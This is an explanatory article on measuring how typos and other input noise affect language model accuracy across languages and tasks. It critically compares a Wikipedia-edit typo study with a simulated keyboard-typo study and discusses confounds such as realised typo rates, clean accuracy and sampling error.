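# Measuring language model robustness to input noise across languages and tasks: design choices for fair comparison

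## What a robustness score measures and why languages are hard to compare

Robustness to input noise is how well a language model keeps answering correctly when its input contains errors, such as typos, missing accents or misspelled words. Researchers measure it by adding errors to the questions in a test with known answers and recording how far the model's score falls. Comparing two models this way is fairly simple, because both can be tested on exactly the same noisy text. Comparing two languages is much harder, because a French question and its Hindi translation are different strings of characters, typed on different keyboards, and the same number of errors may not harm both equally.

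Most early work on the subject was in machine translation. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) tested translation and grammatical tagging on scrambled words. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) replaced one letter in every word of some German talks with one from a neighbouring key. One leading system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 34.2 to 0.6. English-only test suites followed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested four models on five tasks with fourteen kinds of edit. Replacing a single character per question lowered RoBERTa's score on sorting questions by type from 93.1 to 76.3. These figures come from systems that are now long out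 of date.

### Four kinds of typing error

Most studies build their noise out of four small edits. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, show them on a variant of Noam Chomsky's well-known nonsense sentence:

| Typo type | Sentence | What went wrong at the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Colorless green ideas smell furiously. | |
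| Replacement | Colorless green ideaa smell furiously. | The typist hit *a* instead of its neighbour *s* |
| Insertion | Colorless greenm ideas smell furiously. | The finger caught *m* along with *n* |
| Deletion | Coorless green ideas smell furiously. | The first *l* never registered |
| Transposition | Colorless green ideas smell furioulsy. | The right hand's *l* arrived before the left hand's *s* |

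The same group wrote MulTypo, a program that inserts these errors in twelve languages, using each language's keyboard layout. It picks long words more often than short ones. It skips numbers, whether written as digits or words, because changing a number would change the question.

The typo rate is the share of words damaged. MulTypo multiplies the requested rate by the number of words and rounds the result, so a twenty-word question receives two typos at a rate of 10% and fourteen at 70%. The rate a researcher requests (the nominal rate) can differ from the rate in the resulting text (the realised rate). For example, MulTypo may put two typos in the same word, which leaves fewer damaged words than the nominal rate implies.

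All four edits require a script with a key for every letter. Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word, and software called an input method converts it into characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most robustness studies barely cover the errors this process produces.

### Scoring the same question twice

Researchers first measure clean accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly when the text is undamaged. They then damage the text of the same questions, leave the correct answers unchanged, and score the model again. The loss is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the damaged text.

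In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MulTypo to add typos to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in English. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, solved 96.8% of the clean problems, then 95.5%, 94.3% and 91.0% at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The much smaller LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fell from 76.9% to 74.2%, 69.2% and 58.1%. At the highest typo rate, the absolute loss is 5.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 18.8 for LLaMA. The relative loss, which is the absolute loss divided by clean accuracy, is 6% and 24%. Both measures show LLaMA losing more accuracy here. They may disagree when the comparison is between languages with very different clean accuracies, so a reported loss is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

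Using the same items twice, a paired comparison, also makes the loss far more precise. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 clean questions correctly. Typos turn 70 of its right answers wrong and 20 of its wrong answers right, leaving 700 correct and a loss of 5 points. Each of the 90 changed answers is a flip. The standard error of the loss depends only on the flips:

√((0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

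If the researchers had drawn separate sets of 1,000 questions for the clean and damaged scores, the standard error of the difference between the scores would be about 2 points, since the two sets could also differ in difficulty. A gap of two or three points between languages would then be hard to distinguish from chance.

The chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would give, also limits how much accuracy a model can lose. With four options, it is 25%. A model that scores 30% on four-option questions in one language has only about 5 points to lose, however badly it handles typos, so it will look more robust there than in a language where it starts at 85%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), a study of how well models sort user requests by purpose, focuses its typo analysis on the 28 models with clean accuracy above 30%, on the grounds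 that the differences for near-random models are uninformative. Averages over several tasks can mix different chance levels. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, combine seven French tasks with between two and five answer options, so guessing would give 50% on some of them and 20% on another.

### What a typo does to the model's input

A language model usually receives text as a sequence of numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers build that vocabulary largely by frequency. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. As a result, common words become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

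Tokenizers handle most misspelled words as they do rare words, by splitting them into smaller pieces. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", which is a single token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to age. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) give a Turkish example in which the space is missing from "gün sayısı" (day count). Llama-3.2's tokenizer splits the result into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", and the last two happen to be the Turkish words for moon and heat.

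Altıntaş and colleagues also trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers. Averaged over these models, noise such as typos and spacing errors lowered accuracy, relative to its value on clean text, by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages (Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish). Fragmentation may well contribute to the gap, as they suggest, but so could the training text, which contained 40 billion tokens of English and 15 billion of each other language, or the errors themselves, which native speakers prepared by hand for each language.

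There is more direct evidence that fragmentation explains only part of the effect of noise. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, changed how words were split into tokens without changing any letters, so that "probable" might become "prob" and "able". The models usually still understood the task, although their answers changed on some items. Models can also compensate for much of the damage when the characters themselves change. Tsuji and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models to name a word from its definition, kept only the definitions that each model had answered correctly, and inserted one stray character into the most important token. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 93% for 9 billion and 95% for 27 billion.

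### Four reasons for a larger loss

Suppose a model loses 4 points in one language and 8 in another at the same nominal typo rate. Four different things can produce such a gap, so it does not by itself show that the model is twice as fragile in the second language.

A model may score lower in one language because the text in that language received more noise. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) set a target of errors in 20% of the words of a translated test, but the actual rate was 9% in Hindi and 15% in Turkish. Even if the actual rates were equal, the Hindi version of an item would contain about 50% more typos on average, because items in that test average 31 words in Hindi and 20 in Turkish.

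The damage may also have destroyed more meaning, enough that a careful human reader would fail too. Liu and colleagues had raters compare damaged English prompts with the originals. The raters judged that 88.3% of prompts kept both their meaning and their key information at a typo rate of 10%, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%. The sample was only 45 prompts at each rate, and the raters belonged to the research team. GPT-5.2 still solved 91% of the mathematics problems at the highest rate, so a prompt that fails the raters' test can still be answerable. Moradi and Samwald's user study tested lighter damage. Readers found that 94% of texts with one to three minor edits were understandable and still meant the same thing.

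How much meaning a typo destroys depends partly on how many words in a language have similar spellings. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, start from pairs like "form" and "from", which become indistinguishable once the order of the inner letters is lost. They suggest that relatively few English words collide this way and that context usually shows which one the writer meant, but this evidence is limited to English. In French, dropping an apostrophe turns "d'eux" (of them) into "deux" (two), and Yu and colleagues excluded such collisions from their test. The number of errors is also a poor measure of how much harder a text has become for people to read. *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (2019) reports that transposed letters trouble readers more than real misspellings do, and that correctly spelled words also become harder to read when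 the text around them has many errors. A human baseline for each language would help a great deal, but Belinkov and Bisk noted that most of the psychological research on reading damaged text concerns English.

A third possibility is that the model chose its correct answers by narrower margins before noise was added. If it gives the right option a probability of 41% and the runner-up 39%, a trivial disturbance can flip the answer, whereas a lead of 95% to 3% will survive much more noise. Yu and colleagues took the French questions that each model had answered correctly and sorted them by this margin. In all six models, flips to a wrong answer were most frequent in the quarter with the narrowest margins. If a model knows a language less well and more of its correct answers there have narrow margins, the same noise will flip more of them. The larger loss then comes from language difficulty,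 meaning whatever makes a model score lower in a language before anyone adds noise. Language difficulty can also shrink a loss, because a model with low clean accuracy has fewer right answers to lose. Which effect is larger will depend on the test.

Finally, the model may be worse at reading damaged text in that language. Only this effect counts as brittleness, which is the part of the drop in score that remains after accounting for the amount of damage, clean accuracy and the quality of the test. It could arise because the tokenizer splits the language's words into many small pieces, or because the training text contains too few misspellings. Altıntaş and colleagues remark that a tokenizer built on web text may well have a token for "teh", a common misspelling of "the". Such tokens are less likely for languages with less text on the web.

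Reading damaged text seems to be an ability partly separate from general competence. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models faced the same kind of damage on the same task, so extra damage or lost meaning is unlikely to explain the difference, though narrower margins might explain some of it. In a comparison between languages, extra damage or lost meaning could explain a difference in scores.

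When typos lower accuracy by 4 points in one language and 8 in another, brittleness may explain little of the difference. In an invented example with moderate numbers, the realised typo rate is 10% in the first language and 15% in the second. If loss grows in proportion to the rate, the extra typos alone raise the expected loss from 4 points to 6. In 3% of the second language's questions, a typo also removes essential information, and accuracy on those questions drops from 80% to the 25% expected from guessing. This adds 1.65 points, which leaves 0.35 points for insecure answers and brittleness together.

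Published comparisons of languages rarely separate these causes, and two of them report conflicting results for English. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that English usually lost more performance than the other five languages they tested, while Zhao and colleagues found it among the least fragile of eight. The two studies share four languages and one test, but they used different models and took their typos from different sources.

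## Spelling errors from Wikipedia edits: a study where English loses most

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. They compared successive versions of articles in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish, looking for words that an editor had replaced with similar ones. They added a pair of words to their collection, WikiTypo, if the two differed by a single inserted, deleted or replaced character, contained no special characters and had at least two characters each. After inspecting 320,000 pages, they had 15,000 pairs in German, 14,900 in French, 9,370 in English, 8,200 in Spanish, 4,060 in Turkish and 3,300 in Hindi.

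WikiTypo's limit of one edit excludes transpositions, a common typing error, because turning "the" into "teh" takes two replacements.

The same conditions let in changes that have nothing to do with spelling. Wikipedia editors also correct grammar and facts, and many of these corrections alter a single letter. In two of the study's own examples, German *hören* (to hear) becomes *hörten* (heard), and French *veux* (the form of "want" used with "I") becomes *veut* (the form used with "he" or "she"). All four words are spelled correctly. A reader can still understand the resulting sentences, but a swap between "hired" and "fired", or "now" and "not", would change the meaning. Zhao and colleagues, who later reused WikiTypo on a newer model, note that it contains substitutions that change meaning. The answer key may then no longer be right, in which case a model that gives the correct answer for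 the new sentence loses a point.

The researchers tested nine models, all now old. Two were small models that predate chatbots, mBERT (179 million parameters) and XLM-RoBERTa (279 million). Five were versions of Google's mT5, ranging from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, and the other two were Falcon and BLOOM, with 7 billion each. The researchers did not test Falcon in Hindi or Turkish, or BLOOM in German or Turkish, because the models do not support those languages.

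They fine-tuned every model, which means that they trained it further on examples of the task, using clean text in all the languages at once. There were three tasks:

- In XNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The test has 5,010 items in each language, and guessing would give 33%.
- In SNIPS, a model sorts requests to a voice assistant into seven purposes. The test has 1,400 items.
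- In WikiANN, a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in short texts from Wikipedia. The test has 10,000 items in each language except Hindi, which the researchers left out of their results.

### English and Hindi on XNLI

English lost the most accuracy on XNLI in all nine models, although German tied with it in Falcon. The table gives the absolute losses, in percentage points, for mBERT and the largest mT5 model. The other columns are ratios calculated from the study's published counts and losses.

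| Language | Realised typo rate | Typos per item | mBERT loss | mBERT loss per 1% of words damaged | mT5-13B loss | mT5-13B loss per 1% of words damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.0% | 3.8 | 10.61 | 0.76 | 5.25 | 0.38 |
| German | 12.6% | 3.4 | 5.73 | 0.46 | 4.36 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 11.0% | 3.2 | 8.06 | 0.74 | 4.21 | 0.38 |
| French | 11.4% | 3.5 | 6.72 | 0.59 | 3.86 | 0.34 |
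| Hindi | 9.2% | 2.9 | 2.97 | 0.32 | 5.11 | 0.55 |
| Turkish | 15.5% | 3.2 | 4.73 | 0.31 | 3.41 | 0.22 |

No language reached the nominal typo rate of 20%, partly because the researchers put typos in at most four words per text. If that cap applied to the two sentences of an XNLI item together, an average-length English item (27 words) could have typos in at most 15% of its words, and an average-length Hindi item (31 words) in at most 13%.

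Hindi fell well short even of that, probably because many of its common words had no entry in WikiTypo. The SNIPS requests support this explanation. They average nine or ten words in both languages, so the cap rarely mattered, yet the realised rate was still 14% in English and 9% in Hindi. The number of pairs in the collection is a poor guide to the realised rate, since Turkish had few pairs and the highest rate. The rate depends on whether the pairs cover the words the test uses most.

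Even the realised noise rates were high for XNLI. Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) had mined Wikipedia in a similar way, with the same cap of four words, for *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*. Their language experts judged rates above 5% unrealistic for XNLI, partly because heavier noise sometimes changed the correct answer.

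The simplest correction for Hindi's lower realised rate is to divide each loss by the rate. For mT5-13B, this gives

English: 5.25 / 14.0 ≈ 0.38 points per 1% of words damaged

Hindi: 5.11 / 9.2 ≈ 0.55 points per 1% of words damaged

This correction reverses the order of the two languages for mT5-13B, so that Hindi looks almost one and a half times as fragile as English. The order stays the same for the other seven models tested in Hindi, including mBERT, at 0.76 for English and 0.32 for Hindi.

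English still has the largest corrected loss of any language in seven of the nine models. The exceptions are mT5-13B and Falcon, whose corrected losses are larger in Spanish and German than in English. The correction therefore weakens the finding that English loses most but does not overturn it.

Dividing by the rate assumes that loss is proportional to the number of typos. The study used only one nominal rate, so it cannot test this assumption. When Zhao and colleagues put WikiTypo errors into XNLI at several rates, accuracy fell by 7.5 points between rates of 10% and 40% and by 11.4 points between 40% and 70%. Loss may therefore grow somewhat faster than the typo rate.

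The result for mT5-13B hardly depends on this assumption. The model lost almost as many points on Hindi as on English with about a third less of the text damaged, so at equal error rates it would lose more on Hindi as long as loss rises with the error rate in nearly any way. The result for mBERT is also fairly unlikely to change, because loss would have to grow with roughly the cube of the error rate for the model to lose more on Hindi than on English.

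The result is less clear for the models in between, BLOOM and the mT5 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, where the corrected loss is only slightly larger in English than in Hindi. BLOOM, for example, loses 0.51 points per 1% of words with typos in English and 0.49 in Hindi. If doubling the typo rate multiplied the loss by 2.5 instead of 2, all three models would lose more in Hindi than in English.

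Hindi items are longer, so the comparison also depends on whether noise is measured as the share of words damaged or the number of typos per item. Per typo, mT5-13B loses 1.4 points in English and 1.7 in Hindi. The order is still reversed, but Hindi is now only about 1.3 times as fragile. The number of typos is the better unit if one wrong word is enough to spoil an item, but the share of damaged words is probably better if the model can recover using the surrounding words, since it reflects how much context remains.

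Sampling error is a further reason for caution. Before any correction, English and Hindi differ by 0.14 points in mT5-13B, or seven questions out of 5,010. The study does not report how many answers changed in each direction, but if 8% went from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, each loss would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The raw difference would then be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The corrected difference, 0.18 points per 1% of words, would be about three standard errors, which is reasonably strong evidence.

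However, this leaves out the variation between training runs. The researchers fine-tuned each model twice on XNLI and published losses only for the run with the better clean performance.

### Did the typos hit more important words in English?

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute the English result to English receiving more noise and to that noise falling on more important words. They used a program to label the part of speech of each damaged word in XNLI, in the four languages the program supported. English had 4,475 damaged verbs, compared with 2,537 in German, 2,240 in Spanish and 2,227 in French. It also had the most damaged nouns. They cite earlier evidence that replacing a noun or a verb changes the meaning of a sentence more than replacing an adjective or an adverb.

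This explanation is plausible because the choice of words to damage was not neutral between languages. A word could receive a typo only if WikiTypo had an entry for it, and the entries depend on what Wikipedia's editors happened to correct. The extra noise in English also can't fully explain the excess of verbs, which were about 22% of the damaged words in English and between 13% and 15% in the other three languages.

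The share of damaged words cannot explain why English lost more accuracy than Turkish. Typos damaged a larger share of words in Turkish, yet mBERT lost less than half as much accuracy in Turkish as in English, and mT5-13B lost about two thirds as much. English had more typos per item, 3.8 against 3.2, but this difference is too small to explain the gap, because mBERT still lost 2.8 points per typo in English and 1.5 in Turkish.

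Parts of speech could explain the rest only if the Turkish typos fell mostly on words that matter little. The researchers have no counts for Turkish, but its grammar makes this doubtful. Turkish uses suffixes for much of what English expresses with separate words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs, so nouns and verbs make up a larger share of its text. A random typo should therefore be more likely to hit a noun or verb, although a wrong letter in a suffix may leave the rest of the word readable.

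The Turkish errors may have been milder. Language experts working with Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that many errors in Turkish used a plain Latin letter in place of a Turkish one, such as *icin* for *için* (for). This is a single replacement, so it meets WikiTypo's conditions, and such spellings probably appear often in the web text used to train models. If WikiTypo's Turkish entries are mostly of this kind, a realised rate of 15% does less damage in Turkish than in English, and dividing by the rate makes models look more robust to Turkish errors than they are.

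Verb counts are also poor predictors of the losses in the other languages. German, Spanish and French had similar numbers of damaged verbs, but mBERT lost 5.73 points in German and 8.06 in Spanish.

At equal typo rates, mBERT loses about 28% more performance in English than in German, Spanish and French on average. By a rough calculation, a damaged verb would have to reduce performance six to eight times as much as any other damaged word for verbs alone to explain this gap, which seems too high. For mT5-13B, the gap is only 5%, and a multiple of less than two would be enough.

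Both models received the same damaged text, so the shrinking gap must have something to do with the models. The researchers observe that the English losses come closer to the average of the other languages as models get larger. Smaller models may depend more on recognising individual verbs, or may have other weaknesses in English that larger models lack.

A direct test would compare the loss on English items with a damaged verb to the loss on those without one, but the study reports only the totals.

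### Comparing the three tasks

The study also concludes that XNLI is more sensitive to noise than the other tasks. Averaged over languages, mBERT lost 6.47 points on XNLI, 3.87 on WikiANN and 0.72 on SNIPS, and mT5-13B lost 4.37, 1.94 and 0.34. But the tasks differ in so many other ways that these figures are weak evidence of which one the same noise harms most.

Text length is one difference between the tasks, as the researchers acknowledge. An average English item had 3.8 typos in XNLI and 1.3 in SNIPS, although the realised typo rate was 14% in both. Dividing the losses by this rate would therefore leave the comparison between tasks unchanged. In English, mT5-13B loses nine times as much on XNLI as on SNIPS, but only about three times as much per typo. In Hindi, SNIPS had 1,239 typos across 1,400 requests, so at least 161 requests in the "noisy" version had none.

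SNIPS is also too easy to show much about robustness. Every model's clean accuracy, averaged over languages, was between 97.8% and 99.0%. A request to play a song usually contains several words that indicate its purpose, so a model can misinterpret one of them and still classify the request correctly.

With so few errors, tiny changes decide the ranking of languages. mT5-13B lost 0.07 points in both French and Turkish, which is one question in each language. In English, its wrong answers on SNIPS rose from 10 to 18. That is an 80% increase, compared with 60% on XNLI, so SNIPS is the more sensitive task by this measure.

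The quality of the SNIPS text is a separate problem. The researchers machine-translated the English requests, and their example of a clean Hindi request has a grammatical mistake, a plural verb after "I".

For WikiANN, the researchers generated typos with NLPAug, a program that imitates slips onto neighbouring keys, instead of WikiTypo. They did this because many WikiANN texts are only two or three words long and consist mostly of names, which WikiTypo rarely covers. A difference between WikiANN and XNLI could therefore come from the task or from the source of the typos, and the study has no test that changes only one of them. The scores are also on different scales, because the WikiANN results are F1 scores, which combine the share of real names that a model finds with the share of its marked names that are correct.

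Clean performance on WikiANN also varied widely between models, which affects the study's claim that mT5 models are the most robust. mBERT averaged 90.2 on clean text and mT5-13B only 45.2. mT5-13B lost half as many points as mBERT, but its clean score was also half as high, so both models lost 4.3% in relative terms.

A further experiment on this task illustrates the same difficulty. BLOOM had the largest losses on WikiANN, so the researchers fine-tuned it again on noisy text. In English, its loss shrank from 6.12 points to 3.36, but most of this apparent gain in robustness came from a 2.23-point fall in its score on clean text. Its score on noisy text rose by only 0.53 points, from 39.56 to 40.09. In Spanish and French, the noisy scores rose more, by 2.74 and 1.63 points, though the clean scores also fell.

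Whether English loses most depends on the task. English had the largest loss in all nine models on XNLI (tied in Falcon), but in only five on WikiANN and one on SNIPS. In four of the five mT5 models, Hindi lost the most on SNIPS, despite receiving the least noise.

XNLI dominates each language's average loss across tasks because its losses are much larger than those on the other tasks. The Hindi averages also cover only two tasks, since WikiANN had no Hindi results. For mT5-13B, the published averages are 2.91 points for Hindi and 2.82 for English, which makes Hindi look slightly more fragile. Over the two tasks that both languages share, the average is 2.91 for Hindi and 2.92 for English.

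## Simulated keyboard typos in twelve languages: a study where English loses little

Zhao and colleagues generated typos with MulTypo, which can corrupt almost any word and, unlike WikiTypo, doesn't depend on past corrections. In their tests, English was among the languages where performance fell least.

### How MulTypo makes a typo

Once MulTypo has worked out how many typos a text should receive, it adds them one at a time. Each typo takes five steps:

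1. Pick a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. A nine-letter word has 1.5 times the chance of a four-letter word.
2. Pick a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, because people rarely mistype it. The second letter has a weight of 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights in between rise evenly. In "smell", the last letter has a one in three chance and the *m* one in six.
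3. Pick an edit. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%.
4. Apply the edit and check the result. If the word is unchanged or the edit reverses an earlier typo, try a different edit.
5. Halve the word's weight, so that later typos are more likely to land elsewhere.

Replacements and insertions use only the keys directly to the left and right of the intended key. Transpositions swap two letters only if different hands type them. "Form" can become "from" because the right hand types *o* and the left types *r*, but "best" can't become "bets" because the left hand types both *s* and *t*.

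The probabilities are the same in all twelve languages, but the keyboard layouts differ. A character that is missing from a layout has no neighbouring keys, so the program has to delete or transpose something instead. The mix of typo types in the finished text may therefore vary between languages.

MulTypo protects numbers from typos, along with any word that contains a number word. If the English list includes "ten", for example, "often" and "sentence" never receive a typo. MulTypo also skips one-letter words but still counts them when it sets the number of typos, so other words, which usually carry more of the meaning, receive typos in their place. This probably matters most in Russian, where several of the most common prepositions and conjunctions are single letters, such as *в* (in), *с* (with) and *и* (and).

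Halving a word's weight makes repeated typos rarer but does not prevent them. Under these rules, nominal rates of 10%, 40% and 70% would damage about 10%, 36% and 57% of the words in a long text where all words are equally long and none is exempt. The 70% rate is therefore less extreme than it sounds, although some words contain two or three typos.

The program's public release, *MULTYPO* (on GitHub under the group's account, cisnlp), differs from the version in the paper. It can also replace a letter with one from the row above or below, and users can turn off the protection of numbers. In one example in its documentation, the requested rate is 25%, but four of the ten words have typos. Two studies that both name MulTypo as their noise source may therefore have used rather different noise, so it is worth counting the typos in the finished text.

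### How natural the typos look

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people in each language to judge whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo generated the typos in half of the sentences. A random baseline, which makes the same four kinds of edit without using the keyboard layout, generated the rest.

English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 sentences with MulTypo typos natural, compared with 4.79 of the 15 with random typos. The advantage was smaller but still statistically significant in German (8.93 against 5.27), French (9.60 against 6.67), Hindi (9.40 against 6.67), Greek (8.07 against 5.93) and Russian (9.67 against 7.67). Arabic raters judged slightly more of the random-typo sentences natural (6.60 against 6.00), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

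These results come from the paper's first version, which covers seven languages. A revised version from 2026 lists raters for all twelve, but many knew the language only at a basic level, including nine of the fifteen in Georgian and eight each in Armenian and Bengali. The revision also adds judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated MulTypo's typos as more natural in every language, though again the difference in Arabic was not significant.

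MulTypo's advantage over random edits was largest in English, which could bias the comparison of languages. Models may handle realistic typos better because similar ones appear in their training text. If the imitation is good in English and poor in Arabic, Arabic will lose more for a reason that has little to do with the language. This can't explain the whole ranking, because Russian typos looked almost as natural as English ones, yet Russian had some of the largest losses.

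The test also does not measure how much harm the typos do. A sentence can look as if a person mistyped it and still be impossible to understand, and the raters did not judge whether they could recover the meaning.

### Losses by task and model size

The 18 models belong to three families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text. Each family has three sizes, ranging from 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

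The researchers used five tasks:

- XNLI, the test of whether one sentence implies another, with 1,000 items per language.
- Belebele, which asks four-option questions about a short passage, with about 900 items.
- MMMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on many subjects, with 1,000 items.
- MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 250 items.
- Flores200, in which the model translates 500 sentences into English and 500 from English.

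Averaged over languages, XNLI scores barely moved at a typo rate of 10%. Qwen's was nearly unchanged, and even at 70% the OLMo models lost less than 10 points. Belebele was more sensitive, with Qwen falling from just over 50% to around 45% at a rate of 10%. Mathematics fell hardest. Qwen's accuracy dropped from about 40% to 27% at a rate of 70%, and Gemma's from about 48% to 33% at a rate of only 40%. (These figures are for the instruction-tuned models.)

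The contrast between XNLI and mathematics makes sense because a model can often tell from a few words that two sentences contradict each other, and guessing is right a third of the time. Solving a mathematics problem usually requires reading every quantity and relation correctly, and guessing almost never works.

XNLI was the most sensitive of the three tasks in the Wikipedia study but is the most robust of the five here. These findings can both be true because each study compared XNLI with different tasks. However, the two studies' conflicting results for English therefore rest on different evidence. XNLI dominated the language averages in the Wikipedia study, but here it contributes very little to them at a typo rate of 10%, and the other four tasks determine the ranking.

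According to the study, larger models are also somewhat more robust. At a typo rate of 10%, the relative loss shrank with model size in two families, from 9.9% to 5.7% to 3.7% in Gemma and from 9.5% to 7.9% to 4.3% in OLMo. In Qwen, it rose from 5.7% to 8.2%, then fell back to 5.7%.

However, the absolute losses, calculated from the same figures, show no such trend. They are 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3 points for the three sizes of Gemma, 1.7, 2.5 and 1.7 for OLMo, and 1.7, 4.0 and 2.9 for Qwen. The smallest Gemma models averaged only about 24 on clean text, so a loss of 2.4 points is a large share of their score. So whether larger models are more robust depends on whether loss should be measured in points or as a share of the clean score.

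Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the losses from typos, and the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models. Similarly, giving Gemma and Qwen three solved examples in the prompt instead of none raised their scores but barely changed the gap between clean and damaged text.

### Which parts of the prompt received typos

Besides the test question, a prompt usually has instructions ("output the letter of the correct answer"), labels such as "Question:", and often some solved examples. Zhao and colleagues left the instructions and labels clean and added typos to everything that came from the test, including the answer options in Belebele and MMMLU. They also added typos to the questions in the solved examples, but not to the answers.

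Liu and colleagues also used MulTypo but left the answer options clean. In the typo tests that accompany their work on tokenization, Jain and colleagues damaged only the problem text in MMLU (the English original of MMMLU) and GSM8K. Clean options help a model a lot, because it can often guess from them what a garbled question was about. Losses on multiple-choice tests from these studies are therefore not comparable, even at the same typo rate.

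Typos in instructions can do much more harm than typos in a question. IFEval, one of the tests Liu and colleagues used, consists of instructions that a program can check, such as to include a certain keyword. At a typo rate of 70%, GPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 52.9%, a loss of 25.5 points, compared with 5.8 on mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 19.2 points, compared with 6.6 on mathematics. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a response fails if it misses any one instruction. A typo can also change the required keyword itself, and then even a careful reader might not know what to write.

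The language of the instructions also matters when comparing languages. The prompts in the MulTypo study use English instructions for every language, so a model that receives a damaged Bengali question also receives a clean English description of the task. This is sensible if the aim is to test how well models read damaged questions. But people who write in Bengali would often write their instructions in Bengali too, with typos in them, and the study can't show how much that would lower performance.

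### The ranking of languages

The table shows the relative loss at a typo rate of 10% for the eight languages with at least three of the five tasks. A negative number means the score improved.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo | Missing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | none |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | MMMLU, MGSM |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | none |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | none |
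| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% | none |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | none |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% | MMMLU |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% | XNLI |

Zhao and colleagues write that "English consistently exhibits the highest robustness" across all three model families. This is true of Gemma and OLMo, but for Qwen, English ranks fifth of the eight languages, behind French, German, Russian and Arabic. In absolute terms it ranks sixth, losing 3.5 points, and only Hindi and Bengali lose more.

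Gemma's English result is odd in a different way, because its score rose from 56.4 to 57.5 when typos were added. Typos are unlikely to have helped, so the rise probably reflects chance variation in the scores. The researchers ran the models with the default settings of vLLM, a program for running language models. Under these settings, models normally choose each token partly at random, so they can answer the same clean question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The researchers did not rerun the clean questions, which would have shown how often this happens.

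A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If typos and random choice together flip 20% of a model's answers, the loss on the 250 mathematics problems has a standard error of

√(0.2 / 250) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

The other tasks have more items, so the average over all five is steadier, with a standard error of about 0.8 points for a single model and somewhat less for several models together. A gain of 1.1 points could well be chance. The standard error also leaves out chance variation from the solved examples. Every question in a language came with the same few examples, so an unfortunate typo in one could affect the whole test.

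Gemma's losses of 4 to 7 points in Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Russian are too large to explain this way. But its results for Greek, German and French are within 1.6 points of each other, so their order means little.

The order of the languages also differs across the three families. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.71 between Gemma and OLMo, 0.10 between Gemma and Qwen, and −0.24 between Qwen and OLMo. Russian is the worst language for Gemma and OLMo but the third best for Qwen. Bengali is the worst for Qwen and the third best for OLMo, though OLMo scored only 20.3 in Bengali on clean text, so its score had little room to fall. Hindi is the only language in which scores fall by more than 8% in every family.

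Averaged over the three families, English still has the smallest loss, at 2.2%. Greek, German and French follow at about 4%, then Arabic at 7%, Hindi at 9%, and Russian and Bengali at about 11%. The gap between the first four languages and the last four is fairly clear, but English's lead over Greek, German and French is not.

The researchers suggest that models are more robust in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin script. They acknowledge that models lose a lot of performance in Russian, even though it has plenty of training text. Greek doesn't fit the script explanation, since it has its own script and models lose no more performance in it than in German or French. But the set of tasks used for Greek was also easier.

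### Averages over different tasks

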